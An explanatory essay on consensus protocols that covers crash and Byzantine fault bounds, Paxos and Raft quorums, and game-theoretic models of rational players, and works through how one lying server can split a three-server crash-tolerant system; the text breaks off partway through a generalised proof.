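# Crash-tolerant consensus with rational players: why the n/2 bound fails once players have incentives

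## Consensus, crash faults and the n/2 bound

Consensus is the task of getting a group of computers to agree on one value even though some of them may fail. It is a basic problem in distributed computing, the study of systems whose parts work together only by exchanging messages. A bank that keeps its accounts on five servers needs consensus whenever a customer pays a bill, because the five copies stay identical only if every server applies the same transactions in the same order. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent operators maintain jointly, and they need consensus on every new block.

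Computer scientists have had good consensus protocols for decades. The standard ones come with a proof that n computers will agree even when message delays are unpredictable and fewer than n/2 of the computers crash. The proof assumes that every computer that keeps running follows the protocol. This was easy to accept for a long time because, as Efron (2026) recounts in *Beyond Worst Case Consensus In The Era Of Blockchains*, researchers before Bitcoin mostly pictured a few dozen machines under a single owner. When they allowed for arbitrary misbehaviour, they usually had software bugs and failing hardware in mind. The operators of a blockchain are separate parties with money at stake, and some of them could profit from a disagreement, for example by spending the same coins once on each side of it. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults*,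 concluded that a protocol that tolerates as many crashes as possible does not, in general, tolerate even one such participant. The reason lies in how the n/2 bound is derived and in an assumption its proof makes.

### The task and the ways to fail at it

Consensus researchers call the participants processes, servers, replicas or acceptors, while game theorists call them players, a word that covers both the machine and whoever runs it. Each of the n players starts by proposing a value. A player is correct if it follows the protocol and does not fail. A protocol solves consensus if it guarantees termination (every correct player eventually decides), agreement (no two correct players decide different values) and validity (a correct player decides only a value that some player proposed).

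Termination, agreement and validity are difficult to achieve together when some players fail, but any two are easy. Players who always decide 0 terminate and agree. Players who each decide their own value terminate and satisfy validity. Players who never decide satisfy agreement and validity, because they cannot disagree or pick a value that nobody proposed.

The difficulty of reaching consensus depends on the kind of failure. A player with a crash fault follows the protocol until it stops for good, possibly partway through sending a round of messages, so that only some players hear from it. A player with an omission fault keeps running but loses some of the messages it sends or receives. A player with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different players (equivocation). Researchers also study a milder Byzantine case in which players sign their messages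 and cannot forge each other's signatures.

### How long a message may take

What the players know about message delays also matters. In a synchronous network, they know an upper bound, usually written Δ, on the time a message takes to arrive. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but no bound exists.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one player may crash. The other players cannot tell a crashed player from a slow one, and from some starting points a pattern of delays can postpone the decision forever. A well-designed protocol still keeps the players from disagreeing, but it cannot guarantee termination.

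Designers usually get around this either by letting players toss coins and settling for termination with probability 1, or by assuming a little more about the network. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) takes the second approach and defines two partially synchronous networks, which lie between synchrony and asynchrony. In one, a bound Δ holds from the start, but the players do not know it. In the other, they know Δ, but it holds only after an unknown moment called the global stabilisation time, before which messages may arrive late or never.

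Dwork and colleagues suggest thinking of the first version as a game in which the designer publishes a protocol, an adversary then picks Δ, and the protocol has to work for that Δ. Guessing a generous bound and treating any slower player as crashed does not work, because if the guess is too small, the protocol could soon treat every player as faulty.

Partial synchrony is a weak assumption for agreement. If a protocol could produce a disagreement during a long spell of chaotic delays, the network might settle down immediately afterwards, which would make the whole run a legitimate partially synchronous one. A protocol that is correct under partial synchrony must therefore preserve agreement however badly the network behaves, and can rely on better conditions only for termination. The players cannot wait for the network to settle before deciding, because they do not know when that happens.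 *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains that the time they take to decide therefore cannot depend on when the network settles.

### The bounds

Dwork and colleagues give, for each kind of fault and network, the smallest number of players with which some protocol can tolerate t faults. The figures for synchronous and asynchronous networks come from earlier work, and those for partial synchrony are their own.

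| Type of fault | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | t | no number is enough | 2t + 1 |
| Omission | t | no number is enough | 2t + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | t | no number is enough | 3t + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3t + 1 | no number is enough | 3t + 1 |

An entry of t in the synchronous column means that a protocol can tolerate any number of faults. This is possible for crashes because players who know Δ can treat silence beyond Δ as proof that the sender has failed. They can therefore rule out that a silent group is still running and deciding on something else. The n/2 limit on crashes comes from uncertain delays, so it does not apply in a network with a known delay bound.

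Under the stricter of the paper's two versions of validity, the synchronous entry for Byzantine faults with signatures holds only if a designated sender has signed the initial values. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) gives lower synchronous limits than the paper for omission faults and signed Byzantine faults, n/2 in both cases. Its table concerns replicated services, which place stronger demands on agreement, and according to the post, the limit disappears when those demands are relaxed. For partial synchrony, the two tables give the same limits, n/2 for crashes and n/3 for Byzantine faults.

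### Why 2t players are too few

The proof that tolerating t crashes requires more than 2t players compares three runs of the same protocol. Suppose that some protocol tolerates t crashes with n = 2t players, and split the players into halves P and Q of t players each.

In the first run, every player proposes 0, and all of Q crashes before sending anything. The protocol tolerates t crashes, so the players in P must decide without Q by some time T₁. They decide 0, since nobody proposed anything else. In the second run, every player proposes 1 and all of P crashes at the start. For the same reasons, Q decides 1 by some time T₂.

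In the third run nobody crashes. The players in P propose 0 and those in Q propose 1. Messages within each half arrive promptly, but messages between the halves take longer than both T₁ and T₂. Up to time T₁ the players in P receive exactly the same messages as in the first run, so they again decide 0. The players in Q decide 1 for the same reason. Correct players have therefore decided differently, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol solves consensus.

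The delays in the third run are long but finite, so partial synchrony permits them; the true Δ is larger than the time either half waited. The players disagree even though none has failed, because each half must be able to carry on without t players, and t silent players may still be alive. The argument also works for fewer than 2t players, as long as neither group has more than t members. The smallest case is a pair of servers of which one may crash. When messages between them stop arriving, each server can go on alone and risk a disagreement, or wait for the other and risk waiting forever. Decentralized Thoughts (2023) uses this case to prove the CAP theorem, the result that a replicated system cannot stay both consistent and available when the network splits.

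### Why 2t + 1 players are enough

With one more player the two halves can no longer act separately. Call a set of players a quorum if their participation is enough for a decision. Since t players may have crashed, the protocol cannot insist on hearing from more than n − t, so a quorum has at most n − t members. Now take two quorums of exactly that size. Together they have 2(n − t) members, but there are only n players to draw on, so the number they share is at least

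2(n − t) − n = n − 2t.

This is zero when n = 2t, the case of the two isolated halves, and at least one when n ≥ 2t + 1.

A shared player prevents a double decision if it backs only one value. This suggests a simple vote in which each player accepts the first value it receives, and a value wins once a quorum has accepted it. At most one value can win, but possibly none will. With five players, if two accept x, two accept y and the fifth crashes, neither value gets the three acceptances it needs. A working protocol must therefore let players vote again and ensure that a later vote cannot overturn an earlier successful one.

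Dwork and colleagues solve this with a protocol that uses locks and needs only 2t + 1 players. The players take turns as coordinator. At the start of a turn, each player sends the coordinator the proposed values it has heard of and still finds acceptable. The coordinator may ask everyone to lock a value v only if at least n − t players find v acceptable. While a player holds a lock on v, it finds no other value acceptable. Once t + 1 players have acknowledged the lock, the coordinator decides v. At the end of each turn, the players tell one another about their locks, and a player drops its lock if it hears of a lock on a different value that was made in the same turn as its own or a later one.

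Suppose a coordinator has decided v. Then at least t + 1 players have locked v, so at most n − t − 1 players could find another value acceptable. A later coordinator can propose a value only if n − t players find it acceptable, so it cannot propose any value other than v. No player can therefore lock another value in a later turn, the players who locked v never have a reason to release their locks, and every later decision is also v.

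The termination argument uses the condition n ≥ 2t + 1. Once the network has stabilised and the players have exchanged their locks, the correct players hold locks on at most one value between them. The next correct coordinator can put forward that value, or any proposed value if there are no locks, and needs t + 1 acknowledgements. At least n − t players are correct, and n − t ≥ t + 1 exactly when n ≥ 2t + 1. Every correct player decides within 4(n + 1) rounds of message exchange after stabilisation.

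### Three servers and five

The protocols that engineers run in practice follow the same plan. Paxos is the best known. In the version described in *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001), a player who wants a decision picks a new proposal number and asks the others to promise to ignore lower numbers. Each player who promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted, if any. After hearing from a majority, the proposer must adopt the value of the highest-numbered proposal reported, but it may choose any value if no proposals were reported. It then asks the players to accept that value, which is decided once a majority accepts it.

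Suppose there are three players A, B and C, with t = 1 and quorums of two. A proposes x under number 1, and A and B accept it, so x is decided. A then crashes before C learns of this. C prefers y and asks for promises under number 2. Because A has crashed, C can form a majority only with B, and B reports that it accepted x under number 1. C must therefore propose x. The quorums {A, B} and {B, C} share only B, so C learns about x only from B.

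*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a later protocol with the same fault tolerance that uses elected leaders. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. A candidate needs votes from a majority of the servers to become leader. The leader commits an entry of the shared log, making it final, once a majority of the servers has stored it. Clusters typically have five servers, so t = 2 and a quorum has three members.

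Suppose the leader S1 commits an entry that S1, S2 and S3 have stored, and then S1 and S2 crash. If S4 runs for leader, S3 denies it a vote, because a Raft server rejects any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. S4 can then get at most two votes, its own and S5's, which is short of a majority of five. S3 can get three votes, and as leader it copies the entry to S4 and S5. The proof that committed entries survive a change of leader relies on a server like S3, which belongs to both the majority that stored the entry and the majority that elects the next leader. Ongaro and Ousterhout call this server "the voter".

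In both examples the overlap is n − 2t = 1 player. When n is odd and a protocol tolerates the largest possible number of crashes, t = (n − 1)/2, two quorums may share only one member. When n is even, the largest possible t is n/2 − 1, and any two quorums share at least two members. Tolerating fewer crashes allows larger quorums, which overlap more. For example, five players who need to survive only one crash can use quorums of four, and any two of those share at least three members.

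Paxos can work with quorums smaller than a majority. Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman (2016), in *Flexible Paxos*, showed that it needs an overlap only between a quorum that gives promises and a quorum that accepts a value, so two quorums of the same kind need not overlap. With ten servers, for instance, three can be enough to accept values, provided that a new leader hears from eight before taking over. Routine operation can then involve fewer servers, but the n/2 bound still holds. To keep going after any t crashes, including that of the leader, both kinds of quorum must fit within the n − t survivors. Two such quorums are sure to overlap only if their sizes add up to more than n, so 2(n − t) must exceed n, which means n > 2t.

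### What the shared player must do

An overlap of one player is no longer enough once players may lie. Dwork and colleagues' proof for Byzantine faults resembles the earlier one but adds a third group. It divides n = 3t players into groups P, Q and R of t players each. P proposes 0, R proposes 1, messages between P and R are slow, and the players in Q are Byzantine. The players in Q behave towards P as if they had proposed 0 and R had crashed, and towards R as if they had proposed 1 and P had crashed, so P decides 0 and R decides 1.

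With n = 3t, two quorums of 2t players may overlap in only t players, all of whom may be Byzantine. With n = 3t + 1, the overlap grows to t + 1, so it includes at least one correct player. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use this argument to justify the usual design for Byzantine faults. Signatures do not lower the requirement under partial synchrony, because the players in Q can sign both of their stories, and P and R decide before they can compare them.

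A protocol for crash faults can work with 2t + 1 players because it assumes that the players in the overlap between two quorums treat both alike. The papers state this condition only in passing. Lamport notes that two majorities always share a member and adds that "this works if an acceptor can accept at most one value". In the protocol with locks, two values could acquire locks in the same turn only if the coordinator sent conflicting requests, which Dwork and colleagues say "it will never do in this fault model". Raft allows each server one vote per term. Slides from the University of Utah trace a run of Paxos with three servers, one of them Byzantine, that ends in two conflicting decisions.

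Under the crash model, the condition holds by definition. A player who crashes has followed the protocol until then, so what it told one quorum is consistent with what it told the other. Its silence afterwards can delay a decision but cannot cause players to decide differently. The protocol does not enforce the condition. Among A, B and C, agreement depended on B telling C truthfully that it had accepted x, and the proof does not address whether B might gain by telling C something else.

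## Rational players and what it means to tolerate them

Whether B would gain by telling C something false depends on what B wants, what else it could do and how the other players would react. Game theory has standard terms for these considerations. A player's utility is a number that measures how much it values an outcome. If the outcome depends on chance, the relevant measure is expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it might face. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected utility by changing only its own strategy.

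A protocol is already a plan of this kind, since it specifies what each player sends and decides after any sequence of messages. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) therefore treats a protocol as a recommended strategy in a game that includes every possible deviation from it. In the Paxos example, the protocol recommends that B report its acceptance of x, but the game also allows B to stay silent, claim it has accepted nothing, or tell different players different things. Signatures can prevent B from forging other players' messages, but B still chooses what to say in its own name.

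To represent unpredictable delays, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli add a scheduler to the game as an extra player. It alternates turns with the ordinary players, each time picking who moves next and which waiting messages that player receives beforehand. The scheduler must deliver every message within a bound unknown to the ordinary players, and it must eventually give another turn to everyone still taking part. A player who prefers to do nothing makes a default move, so the game continues.

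### Correct, rational, crashed and Byzantine players

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) introduced the Byzantine-altruistic-rational (BAR) model in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, after which the distinction between faulty and self-interested players became common in distributed computing. They were building a backup service for groups, such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, whose members would store copies of one another's files. Nobody administers all the machines in such a group, and each owner could save disk space and bandwidth by cheating.

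An altruistic player in the BAR model follows the protocol even when deviating would increase its utility, so it is equivalent to a correct player. A rational player deviates if and only if doing so increases its utility, and the designer knows its utility function. A Byzantine player may deviate for any reason. Its machine may be broken or hijacked, or its owner may want something the designer did not foresee, such as to harm the other users. The model classifies such a vandal as Byzantine, though an economist might call it rational, because the designer cannot predict its behavior from the utility function that the protocol assumes.

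Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli use four types of player, adding one that can only crash. They assume that Byzantine players and members of a rational coalition know every player's type, while correct players and those who may crash know only their own type and the limits k and t. This assumption is pessimistic, because a real coalition would first have to find its members.

A designer who counts every self-interested player as Byzantine needs no separate rational type, but can guarantee agreement only if few players are self-interested. A protocol that preserves agreement whatever t players do also preserves it when those players do what benefits them most. Under partial synchrony, a protocol for ten players can tolerate at most three Byzantine ones. If ten separate companies run the machines, all ten might deviate for money, and agreement is no longer guaranteed once four do. Aiyer and colleagues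 considered any such limit untenable in a system where everybody may benefit from cheating, and *BAR Primer*, by Clement, Li and colleagues, makes the same objection to modelling rational players as Byzantine.

Modeling players as rational replaces an assumption about how many players deviate with one about why they do. The backup service of Aiyer and colleagues needs no altruistic players. It allows up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine players and assumes that everyone else is rational, so a group of eleven could contain three Byzantine players and eight rational ones. This requires a stronger assumption about motives. The rational players must have the utility function the designer expects, and they must not collude, since the model counts colluders as Byzantine.

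Aiyer and colleagues define two ways to tolerate rational players. Under the stricter one, following the protocol exactly is in every rational player's interest. Under the looser one, rational players may deviate, but the service still keeps its guarantees. The definitions of resilience and robustness below belong to the stricter approach because they concern whether players can gain by deviating.

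### What a rational player may want

A protocol that is safe with one kind of rational player may fail with another, because the two kinds want different things. Research has focused mostly on players who want to save effort, get agreement on their own value, or profit from a disagreement.

Players who want to save effort can break a protocol without meaning to. Clement and colleagues show this for a synchronous protocol by Dolev and Strong, in which a leader broadcasts a signed value. Over t + 1 rounds, each player adds its signature to any new value and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed it. A lazy player can instead forward it to just enough players that it believes t + 1 have the value. At most t players are Byzantine, so at least one of these t + 1 is not and will pass the value on to the rest. A single lazy player therefore saves messages without risking the result. But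 if every non-Byzantine player reasons this way, some players may never receive the value, and agreement can fail.

Blockchain operators face a similar temptation, because checking transactions takes effort and each operator can rely on the others to do it. Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, call this the verifier's dilemma and find that honest checking is almost never an equilibrium in a standard blockchain protocol based on quorums. They make it an equilibrium by adding fines and planting errors to catch operators who do not check.

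Other players want consensus, but on the value they proposed. In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) assume that each player prefers agreement on its own value to agreement on another, and either to no consensus. Such a player gains nothing from disagreement, but it may withhold or distort information to steer the decision. If it succeeds, the result still satisfies termination, agreement and validity. Counting rational players as Byzantine therefore protects consensus but may not stop a player from gaining by breaking the rules.

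Players who profit from a disagreement, as some blockchain operators could, threaten the n/2 bound most directly. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli give a rational player i the following utilities.

| Outcome | Utility of player i |
|---|---|
| The players reach agreement | positive |
| A coalition that includes i causes a disagreement | g, which is higher than for agreement |
| The protocol does not terminate | negative |
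| A coalition that does not include i causes a disagreement | negative |

The paper requires the utility of agreement to be at least ε and g to be greater than ε, for some positive ε. These inequalities alone would allow agreement to be worth more than g, but the paper's text ranks a profitable disagreement strictly above every other outcome.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli defend this ordering by arguing that the existing bounds would already cover the alternatives. If rational players valued agreement more than causing a disagreement, they would behave exactly like correct players. If they preferred non-termination to agreement, they would all behave like crashed players.

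The argument about correct players holds as long as players care only about the four outcomes in the table. It does not cover Halpern and Vilaça's players, who prefer agreement to disagreement but may still deviate, and the paper explicitly leaves aside preferences between proposals. The comparison with crashed players is weaker, because a player who wants to prevent termination can do more than stop sending messages. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli include equivocating to block a decision in their list of what Byzantine players might do. A rational player who wanted the protocol to stall could also equivocate, and bounds for crashes would not cover that.

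### Resilience, immunity and robustness

Let σ be the protocol and s a strategy of the scheduler, that is, a pattern of delays and turns. Let uᵢ(σ, s) be the expected utility of player i when everybody follows σ, and let uᵢ(K→φ, s) be its expected utility when the players in a group K switch to a joint plan φ and everyone else still follows σ.

Nash equilibrium covers only players who deviate alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a game in which it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to play 0, although any two players would do better if both played 1. To rule out such cases, a protocol σ is **k-resilient** if

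uᵢ(σ, s) ≥ uᵢ(K→φ, s) for at least one i in K,

for every group K of one to k players, every joint plan φ and every scheduler s.

"Every group" means the designer needs to know only how many players might collude, not which ones. "Every joint plan" includes plans in which members share what they know and coordinate each message. "Every scheduler" means the coalition must not gain even when the delays suit it perfectly. "At least one i" means a deviation counts against the protocol only if all members of the coalition gain from it.

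The 2006 definition by Abraham and colleagues was stricter. It required the inequality for every i in K, so that no member could gain at the expense of the rest. They wanted to cover a player who has hijacked other machines, or who threatens or pays their owners. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) renamed this version strong k-resilience and used k-resilience for the weaker one, as Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli do. For k = 1, both amount to a Nash equilibrium for each scheduler.

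Resilience protects against players who deviate for gain. Immunity protects everyone else from players who deviate for any reason. A protocol σ is **t-immune** if

uᵢ(T→τ, s) ≥ uᵢ(σ, s) for every i outside T,

for every group T of at most t players, every behaviour τ and every scheduler s.

Under t-immunity, no t players can make anyone else worse off than if all had followed the protocol. Here the inequality must hold for every player outside the group, because the protocol fails to protect people if even one of them is harmed. For consensus, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli take immunity to mean that the protocol still terminates and preserves agreement despite t faulty players.

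Robustness combines the two. A protocol σ is **(k,t)-robust** if it is t-immune and

uᵢ(T→τ, s) ≥ uᵢ(T→τ, K→φ, s) for at least one i in K,

for every two groups K and T without common members, of at most k and t players, every behaviour τ, every joint plan φ and every scheduler s.

The players in T behave the same way on both sides of this inequality, so the coalition compares obeying with deviating under the same faults, and it may choose φ to fit τ. The faulty players may even help the coalition. A common variant, ε-(k,t)-robustness, lets a deviation gain up to a small amount ε, to allow for the slight chance that somebody breaks the cryptography.

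In 2006 Abraham and colleagues gave only the inequality and remarked that for k = 0 it amounts to t-immunity. But when k = 0 the coalition is empty, so the inequality holds trivially and does not guarantee t-immunity. The 2007 paper added immunity as a separate requirement, and later work such as *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) keeps it.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli call a protocol **(k,t)-crash-robust** if it meets the conditions for (k,t)-robustness whenever the faulty players' behaviour τ consists only of crashes. A Byzantine player can imitate a crash, so every (k,t)-robust protocol is also (k,t)-crash-robust, but the reverse does not follow.

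A protocol can satisfy any one of these conditions without solving consensus. For example, three players who never send or decide anything are in a Nash equilibrium, because none of them can bring about consensus alone. A robust consensus protocol must therefore also solve consensus when everyone follows it.

### Knowing the failures or only their odds

These definitions require that no player can gain by deviating under any scheduler or pattern of faults. The requirement is this strong because a player can compute its expected utility only if it knows the relevant probabilities, and these are notoriously hard to assign to message delays (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018, *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*). The usual solution is to fix the environment's behaviour, check that nobody gains by deviating, and repeat the check for every possible behaviour. A protocol that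 passes is an ex post Nash equilibrium, meaning that its players would not regret following it even if they learned the delays in advance.

Halpern and Vilaça apply the idea to crashes in a synchronous network. They define a context as a failure pattern together with a set of initial values. The failure pattern specifies which players crash, when each one crashes, and who still receives its last messages. In an ex post Nash equilibrium for up to t crashes, no single player can raise its expected utility by deviating in any context with at most t crashes. As they point out, this condition is close to the inequality for (1,t)-crash-robustness, but they also allow the deviating player to crash.

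The alternative is to assume a probability distribution π over contexts and require only that no player gains on average by deviating. Halpern and Vilaça mention a player who pretends to have crashed. Suppose that this gets the player its preferred value, a gain of 1, unless t others really do crash. If they do, the survivors count t + 1 apparent crashes, realise that something is wrong and give up on consensus, and the player loses 20. The trick succeeds in a context without crashes, so the protocol is not an ex post equilibrium. If the probability of t real crashes is 10%, the average gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and the player does better to obey. At 1%, the average gain is 0.79, and the player does better to cheat. An equilibrium on average is easier to achieve than an ex post one, but it depends on π being roughly right.

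In a third approach, common in the BAR literature, players are cautious. In *A Theory of BAR Games*, Clement, Napper and colleagues assume that a rational player judges each strategy by the worst outcome the Byzantine players could cause. The player then has reason to deviate only if doing so improves this worst case. Skipping work that matters only when nothing goes wrong would be profitable ex post, but it does not change the worst case. Reynouard and colleagues use a similar rule and value it because such equilibria exist in a large class of games. Robust protocols, by contrast, often do not exist. Clement and colleagues proved, for instance, that (k,t)-robustness is impossible when any player may crash and sending necessary messages reduces the sender's utility.

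### Three players who wait for everyone

A small protocol shows how much the definitions can differ. Player A signs a value and sends it to B and C. B and C each sign the first value they receive that bears A's signature. All three forward every signed message they get, and a player decides a value once it holds all three signatures on it. Nobody can forge signatures, every message arrives eventually, and the utilities are those in the table above.

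No player can cause a disagreement on its own, because the other two, being correct, each sign only one value, and neither can decide without the other's signature. A player who deviates alone can therefore get nothing better than the agreement it would have had anyway. A coalition of two leaves only one correct player, so no two correct players can disagree, and the protocol is k-resilient for every k.

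It is not 1-immune, even to crashes. If C crashes before sending anything, A and B wait forever and both get negative utility. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describes a game with the same structure, in which several agents bargain at a table. They all do best if everyone stays. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k, but a single departure hurts everyone who stays.

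The three-player protocol satisfies the inequality for (1,1)-crash-robustness. Suppose C crashes. If C's signature has reached A or B, that player forwards it and both decide. If it has reached neither, A and B cannot decide no matter what they do, so neither gains by deviating. The same reasoning applies when A or B crashes. Obedience is thus an ex post equilibrium with one crash, although the protocol cannot then guarantee a decision. The protocol would count as (1,1)-crash-robust if the definition did not separately require immunity.

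If C is Byzantine, the inequality fails as well. C might refuse to sign until A sends its value twice, which would violate the protocol. A would then gain by breaking the protocol, because following it leads to no decision. A designer who faces only crashes does not need to consider faulty players who reward others for breaking the protocol.

A majority protocol such as Paxos has the opposite weakness. With three players, it survives one crash, but a rational player can exploit the fact that it waits for only two players. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli proved that no consensus protocol is (k,t)-crash-robust when k + 2t ≥ n, unless it includes a way to reward coalition members for betraying the others. Three players with k = t = 1 meet this condition, since k + 2t = 3 = n.

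### Replacing a trusted mediator

Consensus would be easy if the players had a mediator, a trusted party that never fails. Each player would send its value to the mediator, which would return the majority value to everyone. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues studied when players can reach the same outcomes without a mediator by exchanging private messages among themselves, which economists call cheap talk. Given a (k,t)-robust equilibrium in a game with a mediator, their theorems give a number of players that is enough for a (k,t)-robust protocol without one.

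The method relies on secret sharing, which divides a piece of information into n shares so that any m of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. The players split their inputs into shares, compute on the shares what the mediator would have computed, and reconstruct the result. The coalition and the faulty players must not be able to read the secret by pooling their shares, so m must be larger than k + t. The other players must be able to recover the secret even if all k + t of these players send false shares, which error-correcting codes make possible as long as m is at most n − 2(k + t). Some m meets both conditions exactly when n > 3(k + t).

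Fewer players are enough if cryptography exposes false shares and the players have a punishment strategy, a joint response that leaves deviators worse off than if they had followed the protocol. The rational players then prefer to send their true shares, so only the shares of the t faulty players may be missing. This means m must be larger than k + t and at most n − t, which is possible when n > k + 2t.

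The 2006 results are all for synchronous networks. The 2018 paper extended the work to asynchronous networks, where players cannot tell whether a share is missing or late.

| Network | Players needed | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3(k + t) | none |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 3t | punishment strategy, known utilities |
| Synchronous | n > k + 2t | punishment strategy, known utilities, cryptography, small error |
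| Asynchronous | n > 4(k + t) | none |
| Asynchronous | n > 3(k + t) | small error |

In 2007 Abraham and colleagues revised the cryptographic case, finding that cryptography is not enough in general when n ≤ k + 3t unless the players start with a trusted directory of one another's public keys. With the directory, n > k + t is sufficient.

The synchronous entries do not apply to a partially synchronous network, because they depend on players knowing when a message is overdue. The threshold n > k + 2t, for example, concerns Byzantine faults in a network with known delays and requires a punishment strategy. It is therefore not the counterpart of the impossibility result for k + 2t ≥ n, even though the two inequalities are exact complements.

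The asynchronous entries are harder to set aside. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli dismiss them by arguing that consensus is impossible in an asynchronous network with even one fault, but the theorem of Fischer and colleagues applies only to deterministic protocols. Abraham and colleagues allow randomised strategies in their 2018 paper and require termination only with probability 1. A better reason to set these entries aside is that their thresholds are for Byzantine faults, which makes them unnecessarily strict for crashes. With ten players, one of them rational, n > 4(k + t) allows one fault and n > 3(k + t) allows two, while the classical bound allows four crashes when none of the ten is rational. The mediator theorems do not determine whether three or four crashes can be tolerated once a rational player is present.

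The matching lower bounds do not fill this gap, because they show only that below each threshold there is some game in which the players cannot replace the mediator, and that game need not be consensus. Punishment is also harder to use in consensus. In the asynchronous constructions, a player stuck waiting forever leaves instructions, like a will, for someone to carry out the punishment on its behalf. Abraham and colleagues themselves consider this unsuitable for agreement problems, where a player prevented from deciding in finite time should not get to act afterwards.

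## How one rational player can split a crash-tolerant system

Suppose three servers must survive one crash, so any two form a quorum. Servers 1 and 2 are correct, and server 3 belongs to a rational operator who, as in the model of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, gains most from a disagreement it causes. Server 1 proposes v, a block of transactions in which the operator pays some coins to one seller. Server 2 proposes w, a block in which the operator pays the same coins to another seller. If both servers decide the same block, the operator gets goods from only one seller, but if server 1 decides v and server 2 decides w, it may get goods from both sellers for the same coins.

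### One false report

If the servers run Paxos and messages between servers 1 and 2 are slow, server 3 can cause a disagreement with a single false statement. Server 1 picks proposal number 1, obtains a promise from server 3 and asks it to accept v. Servers 1 and 3 both accept v, which makes a majority, so server 1 decides v. Server 2, which has heard nothing of this, picks number 2 and asks for promises. Server 3 promises, but falsely reports that it has not accepted any proposal. Servers 2 and 3 are a majority, and as far as server 2 can tell, neither knows of an earlier proposal, so the rules let server 2 choose its own value, w. Servers 2 and 3 accept w, and server 2 decides it.

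Server 3 followed Paxos except for that one false report. If it had reported truthfully, server 2 would have had to propose v. The false report benefits server 3 only because server 1 is still running. If server 1 had crashed after deciding v, server 2 would be the only correct server left, and a disagreement requires two correct servers.

Changing what server 3 has to report, or to whom, cannot close the gap as long as there are only three servers and the protocol has to survive a crash. The proof compares three runs, like the proof of the n/2 bound, but places a liar between the two correct servers.

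### Three runs that look alike

| Run | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 2 crashes | proposes v | proposes v, but crashes before sending anything | proposes v and follows the protocol |
| Server 1 crashes | proposes w, but crashes before sending anything | proposes w | proposes w and follows the protocol |
| Server 3 lies | proposes v | proposes w | treats server 1 as if server 2 had crashed, and server 2 as if server 1 had crashed |

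The protocol tolerates one crash, so if server 2 crashes, server 1 must still decide by some time T₁. By validity, it decides v, since no other value was proposed. For the same reasons, if server 1 crashes, server 2 decides w by some time T₂.

A crashed server stops before sending its proposal, so the proposal has no effect on the other servers. In the table, the crashed server has the same proposal as the others so that only one decision is valid. If server 2 had proposed w before crashing, a decision for w would technically have been valid.

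In the run where server 3 lies, no server crashes. Server 3 runs two copies of the protocol. One copy starts from the proposal v, exchanges messages only with server 1 and behaves as though server 2 had never sent anything. The other starts from w and does the same with the roles of servers 1 and 2 swapped. Messages between servers 1 and 2 take longer than both T₁ and T₂, while all other messages arrive as quickly as in the runs with a crash.

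Up to time T₁, server 1 receives the same messages as when server 2 had crashed. Server 3 sends messages as if it had proposed v, and nothing arrives from server 2. Server 1 runs the same protocol from the same initial state, so it again decides v. Server 2 decides w for the same reason. Both servers terminate, and both decisions are valid because each value was proposed by a correct server, but the decisions differ, which violates agreement.

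Server 1 can't protect itself by waiting for server 2, because server 2 may have crashed. Signatures don't help either, because the two servers decide before they can compare what server 3 has signed. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) presents this argument in the setting of Byzantine faults and notes that it holds even if the players have set up trusted keys and the adversary has to choose the dishonest players before the run begins.

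The same post explains why the proof needs a third run. A player who cannot tell two runs apart must decide the same value in both. The two runs with a crash would be enough if some correct server could not tell them apart, because it would have to decide both v and w. But server 1 takes part in only one of them, and server 2 only in the other. The third run, with the liar, combines the two, so that server 1 sees one crash and server 2 sees the other.

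The argument also applies to randomised protocols, in which a server's decision time may vary from run to run. There is a time T by which server 1 has decided in at least 99% of the runs in which server 2 crashes, and server 2 has decided in at least 99% of the runs in which server 1 crashes. If messages between servers 1 and 2 take longer than T, the two servers decide differently in at least 98% of the runs in which server 3 lies. Longer delays bring this figure as close to 100% as server 3 needs for lying to be worth the risk.

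### From three servers to n players

Lemma 3.1 of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli generalises the example to consensus protocols without a baiting strategy, which do not reward coalition members enough for betraying the others. If k + 2t ≥ n, such a protocol either fails to withstand t crashes (it is not t-crash-immune) or allows some coalition of at most k players to gain by deviating (it is not k-resilient).

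The proof begins with crash-immunity. Any t players may have crashed at the start, so the protocol must be able to reach a decision when only n − t players take part. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli then consider a run with k rational players and no crashes. They divide the correct players into two groups, A and B, so that k + |A| + |B| = n, where |A| and |B| are the sizes of the groups. The coalition can give each group enough participants for a decision if

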